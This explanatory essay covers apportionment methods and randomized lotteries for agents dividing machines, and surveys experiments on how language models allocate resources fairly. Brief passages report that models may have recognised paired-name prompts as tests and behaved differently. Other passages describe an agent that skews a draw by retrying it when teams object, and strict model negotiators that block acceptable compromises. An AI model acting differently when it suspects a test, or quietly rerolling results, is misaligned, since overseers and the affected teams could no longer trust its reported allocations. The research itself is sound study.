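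A state near a threshold therefore has good reason to dispute the count. Cipra's *Political Calculus* describes Utah's complaint to a federal court after the 2000 census. North Carolina could count its fairly large military population overseas, while Utah could not count 11,176 missionaries abroad.

Suppose a designer tells an agent to "divide the machines in proportion to headcount, using the same rule every night." The agent would move a whole machine if a team near a rounding threshold reclassified one contractor as staff. If headcounts stayed the same, it would also round the same teams down every night, so a team with an exact share of 1.5 machines might get one machine a night for years.

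### Grimmett's lottery

In 2004 the mathematician Geoffrey Grimmett proposed settling the fractions by lot. His method has four steps:

1. Put the claimants in a random order.
2. Lay their exact shares end to end along a number line, so that each claimant has an interval as long as its exact share.
3. Draw one random number between 0 and 1 and shift all the intervals to the right by that amount.
4. Give each claimant one unit for every whole number in its interval.

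Take ten machines and the teams of 145, 340 and 515 people from the Alabama case, in that order, and suppose the random number is 0.2:

| Team | Exact share | Interval | Interval after the shift | Whole numbers inside | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 1.45 | 0 to 1.45 | 0.2 to 1.65 | 1 | 1 |
| 340 | 3.40 | 1.45 to 4.85 | 1.65 to 5.05 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 515 | 5.15 | 4.85 to 10 | 5.05 to 10.2 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5 |

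Other shifts give other divisions:

| Shift | Division | Chance | Fixed rule that gives the same division |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.15 | 1, 3, 6 | 15% | quota method |
| 0.15 to 0.55 | 1, 4, 5 | 40% | Webster's method |
| above 0.55 | 2, 3, 5 | 45% | Hamilton's method |

An interval of length 3.40 contains either three or four whole numbers wherever it lies, so the lottery always satisfies the quota rule. The strip is ten units long, so the lottery always allocates ten machines.

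With three claimants, this is the only lottery that satisfies the quota rule and gives each claimant its proportional share on average. With four or more, many lotteries do both, and Grimmett justified his choice only by its fairness and ease of implementation.

### What holds on average and what holds after the draw

A lottery is proportional in expectation if every claimant's average number of units, over all the ways the draw could turn out, equals its exact share:

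E[aᵢ] = qᵢ for every i.

Under the lottery, New York would have a 56% chance of getting 27 seats and a 44% chance of getting 26. According to Gölz and colleagues, another 89 residents would have raised its average number of seats by about 0.0001. At the same number of people per seat, counting Utah's 11,176 missionaries would add about 0.015 of a seat to Utah's average. States would still gain from a higher count, but they would no longer gain a whole seat from a tiny correction.

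Aziz's *Randomized Apportionment Methods for Exact Proportional Representation* lists other properties that follow for the averages. The averages favour neither large nor small claimants, each claimant's average depends only on its own exact share, and no claimant's average falls when the total grows.

The actual division may have none of these properties. With a shift of 0.5, Grimmett's method divides ten machines among the three teams as 1, 4 and 5. If an eleventh machine arrives and the agent keeps the same order and shift, the division becomes 2, 3 and 6. In this instance of the Alabama paradox, the middle team loses a machine because the total grew, even though its average rose from 3.40 to 3.74.

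The US House guarantees every state at least one seat. When a state's exact share is below one seat, the guarantee gives it more than its share, so other states must get less than theirs. In that case, no lottery for House seats could be exactly proportional, even on average.

### Cumulative rounding

Adding units one at a time after the draw can lead to the same dead end as LinkedIn's greedy algorithm. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, four claimants have claims of 1, 2, 1 and 2. Grimmett's method may give the first two units to claimants 1 and 3, and then claimants 2 and 4 both need the third unit.

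The lottery therefore has to plan ahead. Gölz and colleagues do this with a technique they call cumulative rounding, which in effect draws an entire roster at random. Three conditions hold:

- Each place in the roster goes to claimant i with probability pᵢ/P.
- At every length, each claimant's running total is its exact share rounded down or up.
- Once drawn, the roster stays fixed, whatever the total.

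Together these give proportionality in expectation, the quota rule and house monotonicity.

In a small case, three coin tosses are enough. Suppose A and B each have a quarter of the claims and C has half. C's exact share is one after two places and two after four, so C must get one of the first two places and one of the next two. The first toss determines whether C gets place 1 or 2, and the second whether C gets place 3 or 4. The third determines whether A or B gets the earlier remaining place. Each place then goes to C half the time and to A and B a quarter of the time each. After four places, all the exact shares are whole numbers, so the procedure can start again.

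For longer rosters, the algorithm starts with a table of fractions giving the chance that each place goes to each claimant. Extra entries link each place to the next and record who is ahead or behind. The algorithm repeatedly picks a chain of fractional entries, then raises every other one and lowers the rest to keep the required sums the same. A coin toss, weighted to leave every average unchanged, decides which entries go up. Each step turns at least one fraction into 0 or 1, and the algorithm stops when no fractions are left.

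Other lotteries have the same three properties, and Cembrano and colleagues describe all of them for totals up to the sum of the claims. Each lottery mixes rosters that satisfy the quota rule at every length, weighted so that the averages equal the exact shares.

### Why population monotonicity cannot be added

Once the random number is known, a lottery is a fixed rule with thresholds like any other. In the example with a shift of 0.5, the smallest team's interval ends at 1.95, so it gets only one machine. Adding six people to its headcount would raise its exact share to 1.501, which would extend its interval past 2 and give it a second machine.

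Gölz and colleagues point out that a state could exploit the lottery by letting the census undercount it, waiting for the draw, and revealing the missing residents only if they would now earn it a seat. If the lottery satisfied population monotonicity after the draw, the state would have no reason to wait, because hiding residents could never help it.

But a lottery has this property only if every fixed rule it might select has it. No fixed rule satisfies both population monotonicity and the quota rule, so the lottery has no suitable rules to select from.

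One option is to give up the quota rule. Gölz and colleagues describe a lottery that works like a divisor method but gives each claimant its own random thresholds. It is population monotone after the draw and proportional in expectation. But for any one set of claims, it amounts to drawing the recipient of each unit separately, with chances proportional to the claims. Few designers would want this lottery, because the team of 145 would get none of the ten machines about 21% of the time.

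Cembrano and colleagues instead let the total vary. Each claimant gets its exact share rounded down, plus one more unit with a probability equal to its remainder, and the units add up to the intended total only on average. This method satisfies the quota rule and population monotonicity, so it is a reasonable choice for an agent that rents machines and can take one more or one fewer, but an agent with exactly ten machines can't use it.

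*Monotone Randomized Apportionment* (Correa, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes these problems as artificial because they arise only if claims or totals change after the draw. This is fair for elections, but machines can fail or be added at any time, so totals can change after a draw.

### Coalitions

Correa and colleagues found a paradox in Grimmett's method that does not depend on later changes. Their example is an imaginary island with 1,100 voters, 11 seats and six parties, so a seat costs 100 votes. Between two elections, 60 voters leave party 5, on the left, for parties on the right:

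| Party | Side | Votes before | Remainder | Votes after | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 110 | 0.1 | 110 | 0.1 |
| 2 | right | 270 | 0.7 | 290 | 0.9 |
| 3 | left | 210 | 0.1 | 210 | 0.1 |
| 4 | right | 160 | 0.6 | 190 | 0.9 |
| 5 | left | 70 | 0.7 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 6 | right | 280 | 0.8 | 290 | 0.9 |

Rounding down gives the left three seats and the right five in both elections, so the left needs all three remaining seats for a majority. Laying only the remainders end to end gives the same lottery as laying out the full exact shares. Before the switch, party 1's interval runs from 0 to 0.1 and party 3's from 0.8 to 0.9, so no shift puts a whole number in both. After the switch, the left's intervals start at 0, 1 and 2, so any shift above 0.9 gives all three parties a seat. Losing 60 voters therefore raises the left's chance of a majority from zero to 10%.

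A method that the statistician M. R. Sampford published in 1967 avoids this. It rounds every exact share down, which leaves k units, then draws k claimants:

1. Draw one claimant with chances proportional to the remainders rᵢ.
2. Draw the other k − 1 with chances proportional to rᵢ/(1 − rᵢ), allowing repeats.
3. If all k are different, give each of them a unit. Otherwise start again from the first step.

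Each claimant then gets an extra unit with probability exactly rᵢ. On the island, Sampford's method would have cut the left's chance of a majority from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 84,000.

Correa and colleagues proved that if no remainder falls among k claimants and none rises among the others, the chance that exactly those k get the leftover units does not fall. They also proved that in any lottery with this property, the chance of each outcome changes by no more than the sum of the changes in the remainders. For 89 more residents in New York, that sum would be about 0.0002.

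Their theorem doesn't cover coalitions of other sizes, or changes large enough to alter a share rounded down. *Sampford Apportionment Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, September 2026) covers both cases, with results derived using ChatGPT. If the total stays fixed, no coalition member's exact share falls, and no outsider's rises, then the coalition's chance of reaching any given number of units does not fall under Sampford's method. Correa and colleagues had noted that this property means voters who want a certain group of parties to win as many seats as possible never gain by voting for a party outside it.

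The condition on outsiders is necessary. Suppose there are two units to hand out and four claimants, each due half a unit. Some pair, say claimants 1 and 2, has at least a 1 in 6 chance of winning both units. If claimant 3's share rises to 0.99 and claimant 4's falls to 0.01, claimant 3 almost always wins a unit, so claimants 1 and 2 almost never both win, even though their shares are unchanged.

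A weaker requirement would let the shares of claimants outside the two coalitions change freely. If one coalition's shares rise and the other's fall, at least one coalition's prospects should move in the same direction as its shares. Aziz and colleagues proved that, with seven or more claimants, no lottery that satisfies the quota rule and is proportional in expectation can meet even this requirement.

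The guarantee also applies to exact shares, and a test written in headcounts would reject every such lottery. Correa and colleagues show this with eight units and claims of 380, 140, 140 and 140, which change to 376, 142, 142 and 100. The largest claim has shrunk, but its exact share has risen from 3.80 to 3.96 because the total fell by a larger proportion. Two of the smaller claimants can both get an extra unit only if the largest doesn't. Before the change, at least one pair of smaller claimants must have had a chance of at least 6.7% of both getting one. If that is the pair whose claims grew, its chance is now at most about 4%.

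All the lotteries in this table have a fixed total and are proportional in expectation:

| Lottery | Quota rule | House monotone after the draw | Population monotone after the draw | Guarantee for growing coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimmett | yes | no | no | only for one or two members |
| Cumulative rounding | yes | yes | no | not proven |
| Sampford | yes | no | no | yes |
| Random thresholds | no | yes | yes | yes |

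It is not yet known whether one lottery can satisfy the quota rule and house monotonicity and also protect growing coalitions. Sampford's method suits a parliament of fixed size, but cumulative rounding seems the better choice for machines, since totals change often and teams rarely need a majority.

### Objections to drawing lots

Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that officials and the public have often resisted lotteries, but they see attitudes changing with citizens' assemblies, which choose members at random and treat this as a source of legitimacy. Aziz and colleagues note that some countries, including Germany, already draw lots to break ties between parties. Neither precedent is close to apportioning seats by lottery, because a state could then lose a seat to another with a smaller remainder, which is harder to accept than losing a tie.

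A lottery also gives the loser a less satisfying explanation. An official can show New York the formula and the count, but after a draw can say only that the random number was 0.2. But the formula's result in 2020 depended on 89 people in a count of 20 million, a margin probably smaller than the error in the count. A lottery would at least make it explicit that the last seat was a matter of luck.

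A lottery may also take a long time to give everyone a turn. Gölz and colleagues discuss a proposal to cut the European Commission to 15 members and draw lots every five years for which of the 27 countries nominate them. In a simulation with independent draws, the chance that every country had received a turn reached 99% only after 30 draws, or 150 years. Cumulative rounding across the draws would guarantee each country a turn within 11 draws, or 55 years. An agent that draws every night could offer a similar guarantee within 11 nights, provided it knew the future shares.

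The most serious objection is that whoever runs the draw can repeat it. The team of 145 people has a 45% chance of a second machine. Someone who tries five random numbers in private and keeps the best one for that team raises the chance to 95%. The published division would look fine, because an honest draw could have produced any result the quota rule allows. Only a long record would show that one team was winning too often.

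An agent could do the same without intending to cheat. Agents commonly retry a step that fails a check, and redrawing whenever a team objects is enough to skew the averages, because the teams that object will mostly be those rounded down. Sampford's method also starts again after some draws, but its probabilities are set to account for this.

### What an agent would need

A program's random choices all follow from a starting number called the seed, so anyone with the seed, the code and the claims can repeat the calculation. Publishing the seed afterwards isn't enough, because the operator may have tried others first. Publishing it before the headcounts close is no better, because teams could then work out which headcount would earn them a machine. The agent needs a seed whose source is fixed in advance and whose value nobody knows until the claims are final:

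1. Publish the code, the order in which it reads the teams and the source of the seed, such as the numbers in a named public lottery on a named date.
2. Close and publish the headcounts and the number of machines before that date.
3. Run the draw once and publish the seed with the result.
4. If a machine arrives or fails later, lengthen or shorten the same roster instead of drawing again.
5. If a headcount turns out to be wrong, correct it in the next draw.

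If no public source is practical, the operator can choose a seed and publish its cryptographic hash before the headcounts close. The hash doesn't reveal the seed if the seed is random and long enough, but it can be used to detect a later substitution, so the operator can't switch seeds unnoticed after seeing the final headcounts. A public source is still safer, because the operator could choose a seed that suits the expected headcounts or tell a favoured team what it is.

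## Language models as allocators: experiments and proposals

In the cases so far, an agent followed some rule, even if its designer hadn't thought it through. A language model given only an instruction like "divide these fairly" also has to settle on a rule. Experiments can test which idea of fairness the model favours, whether it calculates the division correctly, or whether its answers to related problems are consistent. The apportionment paradoxes are inconsistencies of this last kind, and researchers have hardly tested for them.

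### Which idea of fairness models favour

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on ten small problems from a 2007 questionnaire: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each problem lists how much a few people value each item, and the task is to find the fairest division. Each model answered every problem 100 times.

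In one of the problems, three people divide three items and five units of money:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose each person gets the item with their own number. If person 2 also gets the money, each person's share is worth 45 to them, but person 3 envies person 1, whose item is worth 50 to person 3. If person 3 gets the money instead, nobody envies anybody, but the shares are worth 45, 40 and 50. Of the people who answered the questionnaire, 55.1% proposed the equal division and 12.7% the envy-free one. GPT-4o proposed the equal division in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never did. Only Gemini proposed the envy-free one, in 4% of its answers.

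The pattern was similar without money. In a problem where the only perfectly equal division had no other desirable property, 32.6% of people chose that division, while GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. The models more often returned divisions that were envy-free or efficient. They tended to choose the division that was best for the worst-off person only if it was also envy-free.

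However, two of the models answered very differently when Hosseini and Khanna gave them a menu of four or five divisions. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude picked it in over 70% of its answers overall. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked it. The division that GPT-4o or Claude proposes is therefore poor evidence of which division it would pick as fairest.

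A team at the University of Toronto tested newer versions of the same question on a much larger scale. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, generated tens of thousands of random problems, typically with five people and 15 items, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide the items fairly. They compared the answers with maximum Nash welfare, which always achieves envy-freeness up to one item when the claimants have equal weights, so it scores 100% on their measure of fairness. A score of 35% means that somebody values their own bundle at only 35% of another person's, even after the most helpful item has been left out of the comparison. The averages were:

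| | Envy-freeness up to one item | Total value, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 100% | 86% |

Cookson and colleagues conclude that when fairness and total value conflict, models asked to be fair put total value first. The results were much the same whether the prompt described allocating objects to people, heirlooms to siblings or machines to teams.

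Models may favor total value simply because the division that maximizes it is the easiest to find. One only has to give each item to whoever values it most. Hosseini and Khanna saw models do something similar, handing out items one at a time to people who valued them highly. In *Don't Try This at Home*, an earlier preprint by Cookson and colleagues, the random values were less prone to conflict, and divisions that maximized Nash welfare were fairer than the models' divisions and had higher total value, though Claude came close on total value.

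The *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (October 2025) raises the same doubt about newer models. In its simulation, 20 models took turns as the allocator, handing out 50 tasks to 12 smaller models whose abilities differed. The designers multiplied an equality score (one minus the Gini coefficient) by the return on investment to get a combined score. They also ran some simple rules for comparison:

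| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: one of those with the best return so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the highest-scoring model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models. Every model allocated less equally than random choice, and none reached 60% of the efficiency of the simple rule that follows past returns. The designers attribute the inequality to a strong utilitarian preference, but a model that mainly favored efficiency should have allocated efficiently. One reason for the low efficiency may be that the prompt kept only the three most recent turns of history. Another is that some of the models with the best reputations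 for conversation relied too much on the initial ratings and too little on how the recipients had actually performed.

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, asked models to judge a division instead of making one. They gave seven models the same questions that 150 people had answered about ten items shared among four pirates. In one question, a pirate values all the treasure at $236 and their own share at $73, and respondents had to say whether the pirate finds the share acceptable. The share is proportional because it is worth more than a quarter of the total, which is $59.

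The models gave the same answer as the matching person in 55% to 67% of cases. Phi-4, a small 14-billion-parameter model, agreed most often, while GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest, agreed 61% of the time. Most models were stricter than people. When a pirate could see the whole division, and the share was proportional or met one of two weaker standards, people accepted it 86% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra accepted it 19% of the time. The models usually accepted envy-free divisions, however. Han and colleagues point out that strictness has a drawback, because an exactly fair division of whole items often doesn't exist. An agent negotiating for a team could hold out for one and block a compromise the team would have accepted.

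A model also has to decide what counts as a claim if the prompt doesn't say. In *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk 2026), 14 models split $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. On average, people who blamed an outside cause for their troubles got $469 more than those who blamed their own choice, who got $691 more than people whose troubles came from something like heavy drinking. Surveys find similar attitudes among the public, but a designer who only wrote "divide this by need" may not have wanted the model to apply them.

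### Preferences and mistakes

An experimenter can separate a model's preferences from its ability by stating the goal. When Hosseini and Khanna gave models the goal of minimising inequality, GPT-4o achieved it in about 17% of its answers and the others hardly ever did. The models' explanations contained errors such as misidentifying the larger of two numbers or misusing the definition of a fairness condition. Limited ability therefore explains at least part of the gap between models and people.

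Cookson and colleagues found evidence for both explanations. When they defined envy-freeness up to one item in the prompt and asked for it, the divisions became fairer on average. But fairness still fell as the people's total valuations grew further apart, which increases the total value that a fair division gives up. They then posed the same task as a mathematical puzzle, without mentioning fairness or the allocation of goods. The scores of GPT-4o and Gemini now stayed stable, so both models could do better than they had before. Claude still favoured total value. A designer who knows which condition matters should probably write it as a formula and leave out the word "fair".

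These results are weak evidence of how well a current agent can calculate. The models date from 2024, and Cookson and colleagues told them to return only the division, with no reasoning. An agent today can reliably get the right answer by writing a short program that runs Webster's method. Cookson and colleagues similarly suggest having a model interpret people's descriptions of what they want and an ordinary algorithm do the dividing.

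The model is then still responsible for the claims, and it can get them wrong. In *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, Afane, Wang and Chen (2025) asked ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to distribute 1,000 lead-testing kits for children in each of three American cities. The models had to find the data themselves. Afane and colleagues compared each model's top three areas in each city with the three at highest risk. The best configuration, ChatGPT 5 in its research mode, found six of the nine areas, and Gemini found two. The models often used outdated figures or relied on articles that called a neighbourhood vulnerable without giving any data, so even a perfect apportionment of their claims would have sent kits to the wrong places.

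A model can also produce a paradox by correctly following a procedure that has one. In an example from *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025), a model chose public projects within a budget by ranking them by value for money and adding them in that order. Its list matched that of the standard greedy algorithm. If that algorithm skips projects that don't fit the remaining budget, it can drop a cheap project when the budget grows enough to fit a more expensive one that ranks higher, much as the agent in the Alabama case dropped a small job for a large one.

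### Consistency across related problems

A model's answer depends on many things that shouldn't affect a division. Hosseini and Khanna found that answers changed with the order in which the prompt listed people or items. Cookson and colleagues got slightly different results when they grouped the same values by item instead of by person. In the leaderboard's simulation, limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning lowered its equality score from 0.59 to 0.45. Threats of penalties for inequality, or promises of rewards for equality, raised the models' scores by 0.08 on average.

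The wording of a question can even change which standard of fairness a model applies. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models in the pirate problems. When a pirate could see only its own share, the models mostly checked whether that share was worth a quarter of the total. When asked whether to swap shares with another pirate, they mostly considered only their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. When asked whether the share was acceptable, with everybody's valuations visible, they mostly checked for envy. People were also sensitive to the wording, but not always in the same direction as the models. They were much more likely to find a share acceptable than to turn down a swap, while DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern.

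Lukk's experiment shows that testing consistency with pairs of nearly identical prompts can understate disparities between groups. When the appeals in a prompt differed only in names suggesting the claimants' race or gender, the typical model split the money equally every time. Lukk then varied the claimants' circumstances as well, balancing them across prompts so that the effect of the names could still be measured. Equal splits became rare, as one would expect when the appeals really differ, but the average gap between racial groups also rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women from $25 to $102. The models may have recognised the name-only comparisons as tests, or may have learned to treat such comparisons carefully.

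None of these experiments tests for the paradoxes. No published study seems to have checked whether a model dividing units among claimants gives any of them fewer when one unit is added, or gives a claimant fewer when only that claimant's claim rises. Lukk kept the total at $10,000 throughout and lists varying it as future work.

*LLM-Auction* (2025) comes closest to testing a language model for apportionment paradoxes. It trains a model to work advertisements into its answers according to what advertisers bid. The test raised one advertiser's bid from 1 to 100, kept the others fixed and counted how often a simulated user clicked on that advertisement. Before training, the bid had no meaningful relation to the clicks, but the relation became increasingly monotone as training went on. This suggests that training can teach a model to respond to a claim in the right direction. However, clicks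 aren't units from a fixed total, and a tendency over many answers doesn't rule out a paradox in any one of them.

Inconsistency matters because switching between good methods is enough to cause a paradox. Take the teams of 145, 340 and 515 people again, and suppose a model happens to use Jefferson's method one night and Webster's the next:

| | 145 people | 340 people | 515 people |
|---|---|---|---|
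| Ten machines, Jefferson's method | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Eleven machines, Webster's method | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The largest team loses a machine because the total grew, although both methods are house monotone and the model applied each of them correctly.

### Giving groups a proportional say in an AI system

People also disagree about how an AI system should behave, and one response is to have agents with different values debate the question. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents debate for three rounds how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators and other resources among eight patients. One agent had documents setting out an ethical framework, while the other had no such documents or was instructed to favour certain demographic groups. The final division could meet standards of fairness that neither agent would have met alone. But the design does not tie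 an agent's influence to the number of people who share its values.

*Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) proposes using proportional representation to apportion decisions. One application is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's possible responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its predictions as rewards in training the first. Peters cites studies in which the people making such comparisons agreed with each other, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time.

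Suppose 60% of these raters dislike emojis and 40% like them. If a majority vote settles each training prompt separately, the minority loses every time, and all the training data discourages emojis. Peters suggests treating the prompts as a series of rounds and keeping track of who has won so far. About 40% of the prompts would then favour emojis.

A rule that the Swedish mathematician Phragmén proposed in 1894 can do this. Every decision costs one unit, which the people who approve of it share. In each round, the rule picks the option that keeps the highest cost anyone has paid so far as low as possible. If a bloc of n people with identical views has won k rounds, each member has paid k/n, and another win would raise that to (k + 1)/n. The next round therefore goes to the bloc with the largest

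n / (k + 1),

which is how Jefferson's method hands out seats. With blocs of 60 and 40, the majority wins six of the first ten rounds and the minority four.

Phragmén's rule also works when people's views overlap. If 30% of the voters can agree on at least one option in every round, they will be satisfied with the decision in at least 30% of the rounds. Groups that agree less often get a weaker guarantee. The rule satisfies house monotonicity if it decides the rounds in order, as with a roster. When voters form separate blocs, it also satisfies population monotonicity, because it then gives the same result as Jefferson's method. That argument doesn't apply when views overlap, and Peters's article covers only proportionality.

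The guarantee covers the training data, but later steps could undo it, much as the second step of the German system undid the first. If 60% of the examples discourage emojis, the model that predicts preferences may learn to rate responses without them slightly higher. Training that maximises this rating could then remove emojis altogether. Peters mentions this risk to proportionality. His proposal also needs datasets that record which rater made each judgement, so that the rule can keep track of the raters.

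He also suggests "virtual democracy", in which a model predicts each person's preferences and votes for them, so a group can make far more decisions than its members could vote on. In an early experiment with moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, proportional rules took several perspectives into account, while other voting methods followed the majority.

The other use is to combine several language models by letting them vote on each token, the fragment of text that a model produces at each step. Earlier decisions can then change the claims themselves. A model instructed to add emojis may lose the first few hundred votes and then stop voting for emojis, because they would look out of place in a text that has none. The voting rule would then count the model as satisfied.

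### Proportional influence on a fixed scoring rule

A system that keeps track of its past decisions is harder to inspect than one that always applies the same formula. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) ask in *The End Justifies the Mean* whether a fixed formula can also be proportional. They consider systems that rank items, such as possible responses or applicants for aid, by a weighted sum of their features. Each group in the population has its own preferred weights. A proportional formula apportions agreement among the groups, so a group with 40% of the people should agree with the system's ranking on at least 40% of all pairs of items.

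The usual way to combine the groups is to average their weights. To see what can go wrong, picture each group's weights as an arrow. Only its direction matters, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged. If the items are spread evenly in all directions, two arrows at an angle of φ degrees rank a random pair the same way with probability

1 − φ/180.

Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, the direction θ that minimises

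Σ αᵢ · (angle between θ and θᵢ)²,

where αᵢ is group i's share of the population and θᵢ is its arrow. For groups of 60% and 40% whose arrows are 170 degrees apart, the two kinds of average give these rates of agreement:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average of the weights | 90% | 16% |
| Angular mean | 62% | 43% |

With two groups, the proof takes only a few lines. The angular mean divides the angle between the arrows in proportion to the groups' sizes, so it lies (1 − α)φ degrees from the arrow of a group with share α. That group's rate of agreement is

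1 − (1 − α)φ/180,

which is at least α because φ is at most 180. Baharav and colleagues prove the guarantee for any number of groups, as long as the items are spread evenly in all directions.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A group with 10% of the population is guaranteed agreement on only 10% of pairs, while a ranking drawn at random would agree with it on about half. The guarantee mainly protects the group from being overruled on almost every pair, as can happen with the ordinary average. When two groups want exactly opposite rankings, the ordinary average agrees with the smaller group on no pairs.

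The guarantee also holds only in the long run. If the system ranks just two items and two groups disagree about them, one group gets nothing. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed set of weights can guarantee proportionality within each batch of items, though the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches get larger. When they tested the rules on three sets of real preferences, people's views were similar enough that every rule was proportional. When they selected people who disagreed more, the angular mean did much better than the ordinary average, and a rule that could adjust its ranking to each batch did better still.

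Their main theorems are about proportionality, but the angular mean also satisfies a form of weight monotonicity. Suppose group i's weight rises from w to w′ while the other groups' weights stay the same. Let f be the squared angle to group i's arrow and G the weighted sum of the squared angles to the others. The old direction θ minimises wf + G and the new direction θ′ minimises w′f + G, so

wf(θ) + G(θ) ≤ wf(θ′) + G(θ′) and w′f(θ′) + G(θ′) ≤ w′f(θ) + G(θ).

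Adding these gives (w′ − w)(f(θ′) − f(θ)) ≤ 0. The new direction is therefore no further from group i than the old one, and the group's agreement doesn't fall. The ordinary average passes the same test, even when it leaves a minority with almost nothing.

The angular mean violates population monotonicity, but that seems right here. Suppose three groups of equal size have arrows at 0, 90 and 100 degrees, and the group at 100 degrees doubles in size. The mean moves from 63.3 to 72.5 degrees. Agreement with the mean falls from 65% to 60% for the group at 0 degrees and rises from 85% to 90% for the group at 90 degrees, although neither group has changed in size. This would be a paradox if the groups were dividing machines, because two groups can't both use the same machine. But one decision can satisfy both groups, so it is reasonable for a group to gain when another group with similar views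 grows.

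## Specifying and testing an agent that divides computing nodes

Suppose a company tells an agent to "divide the cluster's 48 nodes among the teams in proportion to headcount." (A node is one machine in the cluster.) One team has 400 people and five teams have 16 each. That makes 480 people, or ten per node, so the large team's exact share is 40 nodes and each small team's is 1.6. Three familiar methods give three different answers:

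| Method | Large team | Small teams | Nodes per 100 people, large team | Nodes per 100 people, small teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | 40 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 10 | 12.5 or 6.25 |
| Webster | 38 | 2 each | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Jefferson | 43 | 1 each | 10.75 | 6.25 |

Adams's, Dean's and Hill's methods give the same allocation as Webster's here. The large team's exact share is a whole number, so the quota rule requires that it get 40 nodes, and the five equal teams divide the remaining eight. Any method that satisfies the quota rule therefore gives the same allocation as Hamilton's, except perhaps for which small teams get a second node.

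Most designers would want a team due exactly 40 nodes to get 40, and teams of the same size to get the same number. Here they can't have both, because eight nodes can't be divided equally among five teams, so the designer has to choose.

Jefferson's division is the hardest to defend. Moving one node from the large team (43 to 42) to a small one (1 to 2) would bring both closer to their exact shares. Balinski and Young state that Webster's is the only divisor method under which no such transfer is ever possible. Of the other two divisions, Webster's seems more likely to be the intended one. The large team loses 5% of its nodes under it, while Hamilton's gives two small teams half as many nodes each as three identical teams get.

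An agent that divides the nodes every night could instead give the large team 40 nodes and rotate the three spare ones among the small teams, so that each small team has two nodes on three nights out of five. Every team would then get its exact share on average. This works for short jobs, but a job that needs two nodes for a week would lose one of them partway through.

### Flawed objectives and open ones

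When an agent divides the nodes badly, the designer needs to know whether the fault lies in the objective or in a choice that the objective left to the agent. It helps to check whether another division would have met the same objective and avoided the problem.

Suppose the agent had been told to keep every team less than one node from its exact share. Every division that does this treats the small teams unequally, so avoiding the inequality would require a different objective rather than a more careful agent.

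The phrase "in proportion to headcount" permits all three divisions in the table. Even an agent told to use Webster's method would have several choices to make.

It has to decide which nodes count towards the total. If it includes two spare nodes, Webster's method divides 50 and the large team gets 40. If one node fails, leaving 47, the method produces a tie. The large team's 38th number in Webster's table is 400/37.5 and each small team's second is 16/1.5, so all six numbers equal about 10.67. With 48 nodes, all six teams get the node they are tied for, but with 47 one team must miss out, and the method doesn't determine which.

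The unit of rounding matters too. If the five small teams form one department and the agent divides by department first, the exact shares are 40 and 8, so no rounding is needed. Dividing the department's eight nodes among its teams then gives 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so Webster's method gives the same result as Hamilton's. Using a smaller unit nearly removes the dispute. If each node has eight GPUs and teams can share a node, Webster's method gives the large team 319 GPUs and each small team 13, against exact shares of 320 and 12.8. A designer should therefore have the agent divide the smallest unit that the teams can use.

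Ties can produce something that looks like an apportionment paradox. Under Hamilton's method, the five small teams tie for three extra nodes, both when the total is 48 and when it is 49. An agent that breaks the tie afresh each time may take a node from a small team on the night the cluster grows from 48 nodes to 49. Anyone reading the log would suspect the Alabama paradox, but Hamilton's method with a fixed tie-breaking order never produces it with these six teams, whatever the total. A team can lose a node through the paradox only if at least two other teams are larger, and here only one team is larger than the small ones.

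Finally, the agent may be free to choose when it reads the headcounts. If one person leaves a team of 16, Webster's method takes one of the team's two nodes and gives it to the large team. If the team replaces that person within a week, whether it keeps both nodes depends on the day the agent reads the headcounts.

### Teams that misreport

Teams that report their own headcounts have a reason to inflate them. This table shows the smallest report that is certain to gain a team another node if all the other teams are honest:

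| Method | Small team (16 people) | Large team (400 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | 17 | 433 |
| Webster | 27 | 411 |
| Jefferson | 19 | 705 |

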